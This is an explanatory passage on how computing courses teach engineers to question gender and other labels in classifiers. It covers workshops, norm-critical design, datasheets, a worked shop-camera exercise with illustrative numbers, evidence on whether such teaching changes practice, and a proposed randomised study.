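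According to the University of Kassel's *CritML Workshop at CHItaly 2021*, the three also planned a four-hour online workshop for July 11, 2021. It was meant for computer scientists and social scientists with a particular interest in critical computing and related fields, so the participants were probably readier than most engineers to question a list of categories. A teacher could easily copy the plan. The organisers introduce the concepts and a flowchart of the usual design process. Each small group chooses one concept, decides where in the flowchart it could change something, and applies it to an imaginary system. Everyone then discusses the results.

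The first concept, situated knowledge, is the idea that people always know things from a particular position, shaped by their body, training and place in society. This does not mean that all claims are equally good. In the workshops, participants examined the standpoints of their own disciplines and asked which communities they felt accountable to. An engineer working on the shop's classifier might realise that she has only ever had to explain the two-gender list to other engineers.

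A figuration is an imagined figure that brings together the history, politics and power relations around a technology. The best-known example is Donna Haraway's cyborg, which she used to question the divide between humans and machines. Designers already invent typical users, called personas, such as "Anna, 34, shops at lunchtime". *Re-Imagining HCI* (2020) explains that a figuration always includes history and imbalances of power, need not be human, and can represent the system itself. For the shop, a group might imagine the camera as a doorman. This would remind them, as a persona of a lunchtime shopper would not, that doormen have often decided who looked respectable enough to enter.

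Diffraction is the pattern that waves make when they overlap. The physicist and philosopher Karen Barad used the word for reading two bodies of thought through each other to see where they reinforce or disturb one another. Workshop participants examined how their systems related to institutions, technical traditions and cultural norms. A group could read the shop's stock list alongside accounts by transgender customers. "Women's" in the stock list refers to clothes that anybody may buy, while "woman" in the classifier refers to a person, and the manager's plan works only if the two match.

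Critical fabulation comes from the historian Saidiya Hartman, who studied archives of slavery that leave out the voices of enslaved people and wrote historically informed narratives about what was missing. In the workshops, participants wrote and analysed stories from several perspectives, including those of marginalised people. A student might describe a non-binary customer's visit to the shop from the customer's perspective, then write down the record the camera would make, "man, 14:32". The contrast can reveal a missing category. Inventing a customer is easier than talking to one, but the story is not evidence of what actual customers want.

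Turcios and colleagues, whose framework the last section applied to merged groups, also assessed these workshops. They credited the organisers with getting participants to think about users unlike themselves, but found that the organisers' account didn't explicitly mention social categories or explain the role of social power in the workshop. They also thought the workshops would be difficult to replicate, because the exercises had lost their connection to the theory behind them. Klumbytė and colleagues maintain that power relations were a clear focus. Both descriptions could be accurate if participants discussed power without having to apply the idea to a particular set of labels. A teacher who wants students to examine categories should therefore give each group an actual set of labels to examine.

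### What does the design treat as normal?

Norm-critical teaching developed in Sweden, where it became widely known around 2010. It grew out of dissatisfaction with lessons in tolerance, which ask the majority to accept a minority and so still treat the majority as the standard. A norm-critical teacher asks students to examine that standard, including who benefits from it and who never has to explain themselves.

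The Swedish designers Karin Ehrnberger, Minna Räsänen and Sara Ilstedt have applied the idea to objects. In 2012, they published designs for a drill that looked like a kitchen blender and a blender that looked like a drill. The drill, named Dolphia, was pale and rounded, while the blender, named the Mega Hurricane Mixer, was dark and rugged. The swap made it easy to see that the usual shapes and colours express ideas about men and women as well as what each tool does.

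A class could do something similar with a classifier by turning its label set into a sign for the shop door, such as "Every visitor must look like either a woman or a man". Most students would hesitate to put up the sign and would then have to explain why the same rule is acceptable inside the software. They could also reverse a default by requiring the program to label each person "gender unknown" unless that person had stated a gender. The designers would then need a reason for every guess.

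Karin Danielsson, Andrea Aler Tubella and two colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden brought queer theory to the subject in *Queer Eye on AI* (2023). Queer theory studies how societies come to treat heterosexuality and two fixed genders as normal. Judith Butler, whose work supplied the test of 16 language models described earlier, is one of its founders. The paper examines the conflict between binary categories in AI systems and fluid identities. If some people's gender changes over time or with the situation, a third label won't be enough, because the system would still store one fixed answer for them. Students who start from queer theory therefore have to ask how many labels there should be, how long a label should last and who may change it.

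A weakness of norm criticism is that students can apply it to any norm, including good ones. The rule "Nobody under 18 may buy beer" makes adulthood a condition for being served, and most people would keep it after examining it. Students still need some way to decide which norms to defend.

### Lists of questions

Lists of questions require less theory. Gendered Innovations' *Analyzing Gender and Intersectionality in Machine Learning* tells teams to begin with a system's purpose and ask how they set its priorities, whom it will benefit and whom it will leave out or put at risk. They should then ask how gender norms, structural racism and differences in wealth shape the work. They should also record how the data was collected and annotated, who the annotators were and what instructions they received.

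Another question on the list is whether a program should use gender at all. According to the list, gender may be appropriate for advertising clothes, which are often made for one gender, but not for advertising jobs, which everyone should be able to see. If a team removes gender, it should check whether other features, such as occupation or being a single parent, still indicate it. The clothing example shows that even a careful list contains norms, because a norm-critical teacher would ask why a man should not see an advertisement for a skirt.

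One of its questions is about what happens after release. A program that bids for advertising space may treat women and men alike in testing, but if its competitors target women, it may lose the auctions for women's attention and show its advertisements mostly to men. So a team can't answer every question by looking only at its own system. *Machine Learning*, the Stanford project's case study, adds that anyone who collects more diverse data should go beyond convenient divisions such as woman/man and black/white.

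Ciston's field guide is for people who use datasets that somebody else made, which is how many engineers get their categories. Ciston argues that taking no position on a dataset's ethical questions is also a position. The guide advises engineers to check a dataset's licence and terms of use, find out how others have used it, look for problems with consent, and stop at each stage of the work to ask where the data came from. It also advises them to involve the people the data affect and to be willing to pause or abandon the project.

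The guide mentions a comparison that would work well in class. Wouter Van Rossem and Annalisa Pelizza examined how European countries record information about migrants, and found that some used more specific categories than others for things such as education and marital status. Students who see two different official lists for the same thing would find it hard to believe that either was taken directly from reality.

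Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, drew their advice from other researchers. They found 268 papers at two AI ethics conferences that mentioned intersectionality, the study of how forms of discrimination such as racism and sexism combine. They kept the 63 that went beyond comparing error rates between subgroups, extracted 206 recommendations and sorted them into five themes. AI experts should

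- insist on working in interdisciplinary teams;
- reflect on their own position and how it affects their work;
- approach affected communities and help them become co-owners of a project;
- engage with power and the social context;
- examine how data and metrics frame a problem, and what they leave out.

Only the last theme is mainly about data. The researchers' opening example helps explain why. In a scandal that came to light in 2019, Dutch authorities used algorithms to help pursue about 26,000 families wrongly for childcare benefit fraud. Families with dual nationality suffered disproportionately. An engineer could have equalised the error rates for single and dual nationals, but that would not have explained why a second nationality had become a reason for suspicion, or helped a family contest the accusation.

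These recommendations are harder to follow than a checklist, because an engineer can't quickly complete an item like "engage with power." When Vethman and colleagues discussed them with 27 people at a Dutch research institute and in a survey, experts said they worried about not knowing enough to apply them. The first theme partly addresses that worry, since an engineer who works with a sociologist doesn't need the same expertise.

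### Datasheets and model cards

Answers are of little use to the next team if nobody writes them down. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those for electronic components, with answers to a standard set of questions about why people made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what others should and shouldn't use it for, and who will maintain it. One question is whether the dataset identifies groups, such as by age or gender, and if so, how. For many face datasets, a truthful answer would be that annotators guessed each person's group from a photograph.

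Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, proposed a similar document for trained models in 2019. A model card describes the model's intended use, its training and test data, its results for different groups, ethical considerations, and warnings. The cards that describe models in *Value Cards* are named after these. One of Mitchell and colleagues' examples was a program that detects smiles. They reported its errors for women and men, then warned that the dataset's gender labels were binary and that the program still needed testing across a wider range of genders.

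A warning like that shows users what the test did not cover, but the smile detector's results were still available for only two genders. Both forms also depend on specific answers. "Gender: male, female" would fill the space on a datasheet without recording who chose the two labels, what annotators were told to look for, or what they did when they could not tell. *Machine Learning* proposes that conferences and journals require standard information about datasets, which would at least let reviewers reject such an answer.

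### An exercise on the shop's classifier

The following exercise is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose the shop sells clothes for adults and the manager plans to use the camera's counts to decide how much to order for women and for men. Students work in groups of three or four and write down each answer before going on.

They first list the system's categories, "woman" and "man". The list should also include answers the system cannot give, so they note that "cannot tell" is missing, because the 50% threshold puts every case in one of the two categories.

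Next they find out who chose the categories. The manager asked for a count of women and men because suppliers divide clothes that way. The engineer took the labels from a public dataset, whose makers had followed earlier datasets. The annotators decided which label to give each face, and the visitors had no part in any of these choices.

The students then look for people who fit neither category. Non-binary adults are an obvious answer, and children are easier to overlook. A six-year-old girl is not a woman, but the program has to label her a woman or a man. Transgender men belong on a separate list, because "man" fits them, but the program may not give them that label.

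Each group now changes one category to trace the effects. One group adds "child", for anybody who looks under 13, remembering how adding the same category changed CLIP's answers. To make this change, the engineer would have to relabel the training photographs and retrain the model.

Before any test, the group predicts whose results will change. It assumes that 1,000 people visit the shop in a week, and that the old program labelled every adult correctly but labelled most children as women because their faces are smooth. It expects the new program to recognise 90% of children and to mistake 5% of women and about 1% of men for children.

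| Visitors | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| 420 women | 420 woman | 399 woman, 21 child |
| 420 men | 420 man | 416 man, 4 child |
| 10 non-binary adults | 5 woman, 5 man | 5 woman, 5 man |
| 150 children | 100 woman, 50 man | 10 woman, 5 man, 135 child |
| Total | 525 woman, 475 man | 414 woman, 426 man, 160 child |

The old program reports that 52.5% of visitors are women. With the new category, women make up 414 of the 840 visitors labelled as adults, or 49.3%, so the manager would order slightly more clothes for men than for women. The new figure is more useful for ordering adult clothes, but the program now labels 21 women as children, and nothing has improved for the ten non-binary visitors. To check the predictions, the group would need photographs of people who had given their own age and gender.

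Finally, the students justify their choice in a paragraph that could go into a model card. One group might write:

> The labels mean "looks like a woman", "looks like a man" and "looks under 13". We copied the first two, and added the third because the shop sells only adult sizes. Non-binary visitors still get a wrong label, and the system will count some women as children. The manager wants the numbers for ordering stock. The till already records how many women's and men's garments people buy, so we recommend using the sales records and not having the camera classify gender.

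This group started out improving a list and ended up advising the shop to drop it, because the group had to state what decision the numbers were for. The manager could reasonably object that sales don't include people who left because they found nothing they liked. The group would then have to say whether learning about those people is worth classifying everyone who walks in. A teacher can grade the answer on whether the students identify who loses and consider an alternative, without requiring a particular conclusion.

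### Noticing, justifying and sharing the decision

At the end of the exercise, the students have noticed a norm and justified a decision about it, but they have not asked any non-binary visitors for their views. The proposals differ mainly in how far they go towards doing that.

Norm-critical teaching and the four feminist concepts mostly train people to notice norms. Even a junior engineer with no authority over the product can do this, and people have to notice a norm before they can defend or change it. But an engineer can notice that a list includes only two genders and still use it.

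Embedded EthiCS, Value Cards, question lists and datasheets go further by prompting engineers to give reasons. How much this achieves depends on who reads the reasons. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark uses two genders for a good reason, and its makers' explanation is useful to anyone who wants to question that choice. But the police could truthfully state the Uyghur alarm's purpose and error rates in a datasheet, and their superiors might be satisfied.

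Value sensitive design asks engineers to consult the people affected, although the designers usually still decide. Vethman and colleagues want communities to be co-owners. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes one way to share the labelling: feminist workshops where a community annotates data together and discusses the work as it goes. The workshops draw on feminist organising in Latin America and on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who held that people learn through dialogue rather than by being handed knowledge. When participants disagree about a label, the discussion can lead them to revise the category, whereas a majority vote would hide the disagreement.

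Sharing a decision takes time, often from people who have little to spare, and those people may disagree. Some non-binary customers might want a third label so that the shop would know they exist. Others might not want a camera to single them out. An engineer who consults both groups still needs a fair way to decide between what they want, and leaving gender out may be the only option both can accept.

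Engineers also can't share a decision they don't make. In the annotation companies that Miceli and colleagues studied, clients set the categories, and in the shop, the manager was the first to ask for a count of women and men. Most of these proposals are aimed at students and engineers, but Vethman and colleagues' workshop also included project managers and a human rights lawyer, who may have more say over whether a system should sort people at all.

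## Does this teaching change what engineers do?

A course could make students more interested in ethics, better at spotting a design choice such as listing only two genders, better at reasoning about that choice, or more likely to act differently at work. Researchers have often measured interest and confidence but have rarely measured the other outcomes. No published evaluation seems to have tested whether students pay more attention to categories.

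### Interest and confidence

Diane Horton and five colleagues at the University of Toronto ran one of the few evaluations with a comparison group. In early 2021 they added two sessions on COVID-19 contact tracing to a computer science course. Students argued for an assigned stakeholder, such as a health professional or someone who put privacy first. Somerset's *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'* gives the main figures. The study compared 217 students in this course with 624 in a similar course without the sessions. At the start and the end, both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them. The average total, out of a possible 42, rose from 28.1 to 32.4 with the sessions and from 27.9 to 28.2 without them.

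The extra gain of 3.9 points is about two thirds of a point per question, which is a lot for two classes. However, the students were not randomly assigned, and the group that had the sessions included a smaller share of women (24% against 38%). The two groups started with almost the same scores, so a difference in earlier interest is unlikely to explain the result.

Part of the gain seems to fade. In the Toronto team's 2023 follow-up, as summarised in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), scores fell between semesters and recovered after another session. Several sessions in one semester raised confidence no more than one did. In its own summary, in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*, the team concludes that a modest number of sessions spread over a degree may be enough.

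In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues evaluated a programme at Northeastern University in Boston that teaches part of value sensitive design. In autumn 2021, its instructors taught modules of at most two class periods in five computing courses. Students rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before and after the modules. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and their rules for excluding answers in advance, and these rules left 189 of the 416 students.

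| Statement (shortened) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All technology design involves values at several points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

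The last statement was a check, because a module cannot change how sure students were before they enrolled. Agreement with it still rose by 0.08, as much as for the second statement and slightly more than for the fourth. Only the first and third statements showed a significantly larger change than the check. Many students had already given the most extreme answer to the others, which left little room for improvement.

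Students also tended to agree afterwards that the module had made them better at noticing ethical implications (4.13) and had motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers (4.03). They tended to disagree that it had improved their programming (2.58), so they weren't just agreeing out of politeness. But the study had no comparison group, and its last survey closed within two weeks of the final session.

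A larger survey raises a doubt about confidence as a goal. For *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States. Those who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism were more confident that they could handle ethical issues (a standardised coefficient of 0.30, where 0 means no association). They also agreed more with statements that the researchers call techno-solutionist (0.17), such as "Biases in datasets can always be corrected with the right techniques." Someone who believes this might respond to a two-gender classifier by collecting more photographs of women and men rather than questioning its two categories.

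The survey can't show that the courses caused either difference, since optimistic people may be more likely to take them. It also covered only dedicated courses, not sessions inside technical ones.

### Spotting a choice and reasoning about it

Students who agree that all design involves values may still overlook the values in a particular list of labels. To test for this, researchers have to give people a dataset and see what they notice without a hint.

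Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, came closest to testing this. She asked engineers to think aloud as they worked with an unfamiliar facial recognition dataset, and gave some of them a datasheet describing it. Those with the datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often, and relied on it heavily to understand them. But the experiment tested a document rather than a course, and it covered ethical issues in general, so an engineer who worried about consent but never questioned the labels would still have noticed an ethical issue.

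In one module at Northeastern, students looked for sources of bias in facial recognition tools, then wrote an analysis of an AI application of their choice, including who might be affected and whose values might conflict. Teaching assistants graded these analyses, but the study used only the surveys. Kopec and colleagues say they could not easily measure ethical reasoning because they had no philosophy doctoral students, whose labour is relatively cheap, to help.

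Evidence on reasoning is thin. Abdalla and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which students on a computing ethics course discussed hypothetical cases, such as whether to deliver possibly faulty software on time. Few referred to the ethical theories they had studied. That may not matter much, because someone can give good reasons for adding a "cannot tell" category to a classifier without mentioning an ethical theory. The Defining Issues Test, a long-established measure of moral reasoning, would add little evidence. Its dilemmas include a father who considers stealing food during a famine, and a student could do well on it without having thought about who chose a dataset's labels.

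### From the classroom to a job

The Toronto team's 2024 study followed students into work placements. According to its published summary, the results suggest that the sessions helped students recognise ethical issues at work, and students reported using what they had learned. This is the most direct evidence that the teaching lasts beyond the classroom, but the team calls for further assessment. A student's report that a session helped is also weaker evidence than a record of what the student did.

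In *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning* (2022), Cech and Finelli surveyed 120 American engineers who had finished their highest degree about nine years earlier on average. Each imagined discovering that their boss was falsifying data about a phone's facial recognition camera. In one of four versions, the boss lied about whether the camera worked equally well on light and dark skin. Engineers who remembered being taught about ethical responsibilities were less inclined to call the problem irrelevant to their work, by one point on a five-point scale, but they were hardly more comfortable reporting it.

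Engineers who care about ethics may simply remember their ethics classes better. The scenario also told them what was wrong, and falsifying data is wrong under almost any view of race. An engineer asked to sort faces into "light" and "dark" gets no such warning.

Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. All came from institutions that taught some AI ethics. Of the six considerations they ranked, pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. Some students had applied to companies linked to practices that worried them, such as invading people's privacy. When the researchers pointed this out, only 55% of these students said they were now less likely to apply. The survey had no comparison group of students who hadn't been taught AI ethics, so it can't show that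 the courses failed. Students who need a job may also have learned a good deal about ethics but be unable to afford to act on it.

### What practising engineers can change

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work. Later studies describe routine fairness tests, and some teams that consider sensitive attributes while they are still deciding what problem to solve. A label set is easiest to change at that stage, because nobody has yet labelled the data.

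Courses may deserve little of the credit. Practitioners often traced their awareness to company policies and, in Europe, to privacy law. Many still lacked training. Most of the evidence is also self-reported. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments.

Documentation has also become more common, and some companies now count it in performance reviews. It is less clear whether it changes products. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers interviewed 14 people at one large technology company and had them answer questions from a datasheet. Deng and colleagues report its finding that practitioners documented data piecemeal, with little connection to goals such as fairness. They also describe practitioners' worry that documentation may become an exercise in compliance.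 In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) similarly found that engineers lacked practical guidance for applying ethical principles during development. Boyd's experiment gives some reason to think datasheets help engineers notice problems, but none of these studies shows that a datasheet led anyone to change a list of categories.

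These studies also don't establish who in a company can change a label set. Research cited by Abdalla and colleagues found that engineers often lacked the power to address their ethical concerns, which were mostly about how others would use a technology rather than its design. A label set is part of the design, so engineers may have more say over it. They probably have the least say when a client has specified the labels. The clearest changes described so far were made at the company level, when Google removed gendered labels from its image service and Microsoft withdrew gender prediction. Outside criticism is a more likely cause of both changes than ethics courses.

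### Objections to relying on education

Teaching engineers about categories can be useful even when they don't choose the categories themselves. An engineer at a federal agency can't drop a race from a list the law requires, but she can record where the list came from and object when a colleague wants to reuse it for another purpose. An engineer whose client supplies the list can ask what decision it is for, as the students in the shop exercise did. This role is modest and requires a manager who will listen, so teaching the people who commission systems may do more good than another session for programmers.

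A short module could also do harm by giving engineers false confidence. Padiyath and colleagues' findings on techno-solutionism make this plausible, and AI experts told Vethman and colleagues that optimism about technology was a barrier to the researchers' recommendations. Yet some confidence seems useful. Among the people in Padiyath's survey who had noticed an ethical problem at work, those who had acted on it were more confident in their own abilities and in how workplaces respond, though acting may have made them more confident. Nobody appears to have compared students' confidence with their skill at finding problems in a dataset, so it is not known whether that confidence is false.

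Another worry is that engineers will treat a session on gender as a substitute for people who know the subject. At Northeastern, agreement that designers need experts from other disciplines was already high and barely changed. In Padiyath's survey, people who had taken an ethics course were not significantly more likely to value the perspectives of marginalised groups. Broader courses might do better, but the case for them rests largely on experience. *Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers* (Khan, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025), for example, is based on its authors' own written reflections. Universities would also need people to teach such courses. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts want ethics throughout the AI curriculum, but that many institutions are already short of staff who can teach AI.

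The charge that such teaching promotes one political view of gender or race is harder to dismiss. The Toronto team answers with a rule, "Don't proselytize", which means teaching students how to think about a problem and not what to conclude, but teachers may not follow it. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) notes that instructors have reported such objections only informally and that supporters have answered them only with arguments, so it remains unclear whether courses become politicised.

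The charge is partly justified, at least against the tests. On Padiyath's index, people score higher for critical reflection if they agree that social justice should be a fundamental consideration in designing any computing system. A student who reasonably thinks social justice has no bearing on a program that sorts bolts by size would score lower. If a university judged its teachers by such scores, it would reward them for changing students' opinions. Assessing how well students defend a decision would avoid this, provided that a student could get full marks for keeping two genders.

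Finally, engineers may have no business settling what gender is, since nobody elected them and most have no training in the subject. But designers who give a program two gender labels have already settled it, also without a mandate. Engineers don't need a theory of gender to notice this, tell whoever commissioned the system, and suggest a design that avoids the question, such as one that only counts visitors. Passing the decision to the shop manager doesn't supply a mandate, since nobody elected the manager either. For decisions that affect people's rights, the engineer's best contribution may be to show that a choice exists, so that a legislature or a court can make it.

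### A study that could settle the question

To test this convincingly, researchers would start by randomly assigning whole classes rather than individual students, because classmates would tell each other about the lesson. Half the classes would have a session on examining categories. The rest would have an equally long session on another topic, such as cleaning data, so that extra attention from a visiting teacher could not explain the result.

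Some months later, in a different course, every student would build a small labelled dataset for an imaginary client. The instructions would not mention ethics. One client might want to count shoppers by gender, and another might need to keep under-18s from buying beer. The second brief matters because the law sets the age limit, so students who had only learned to object to every category would do badly on it. The project would count towards the grade, so nearly everyone would hand it in.

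Assessors would then mark the datasets without knowing which session each student had attended. They would check whether the student had recorded who chose the labels, provided for people who fit none of them, and asked what the client would do with the result. Someone would first have to remove phrases like "situated knowledge" from the students' notes, since they would reveal the session. The assessors should include engineers, people whom the labels describe badly, and people who disagree about gender. If the assessors could not agree on the marks, the researchers would learn that the test depended on a political view.

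The study would have to be large. Suppose 20% of students question a client's list without the session and the researchers hope to detect a rise to 35%. For an 80% chance of finding such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of students needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.20)² ≈ 135

That would be enough if students were independent of one another. But *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) points out that learning can vary widely between groups, depending on who takes part and how the teaching goes. If 5% of the variation in results lies between classes of 30, the researchers must multiply the number of students by 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45. They would need about 330 students, or 11 classes, in each group. Northeastern's study covered seven classes altogether, so several universities would have to take part.

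The researchers could test datasheets at the same time by giving a blank one to a random half of the students in every class. If students who had only the datasheet did as well as those who had the session, companies could get the same benefit by requiring datasheets, without waiting to hire graduates who had been taught this way.

To learn about conduct at work, the researchers would follow the students into their first jobs and ask for examples of label sets they had worked on, with confidential details removed. They would record separately whether the engineer had questioned the labels and whether the labels had changed. If the trained engineers raised more questions but their employers kept the same labels, the teaching would have worked as far as it could, and any further effort should go into changing who decides on the labels.
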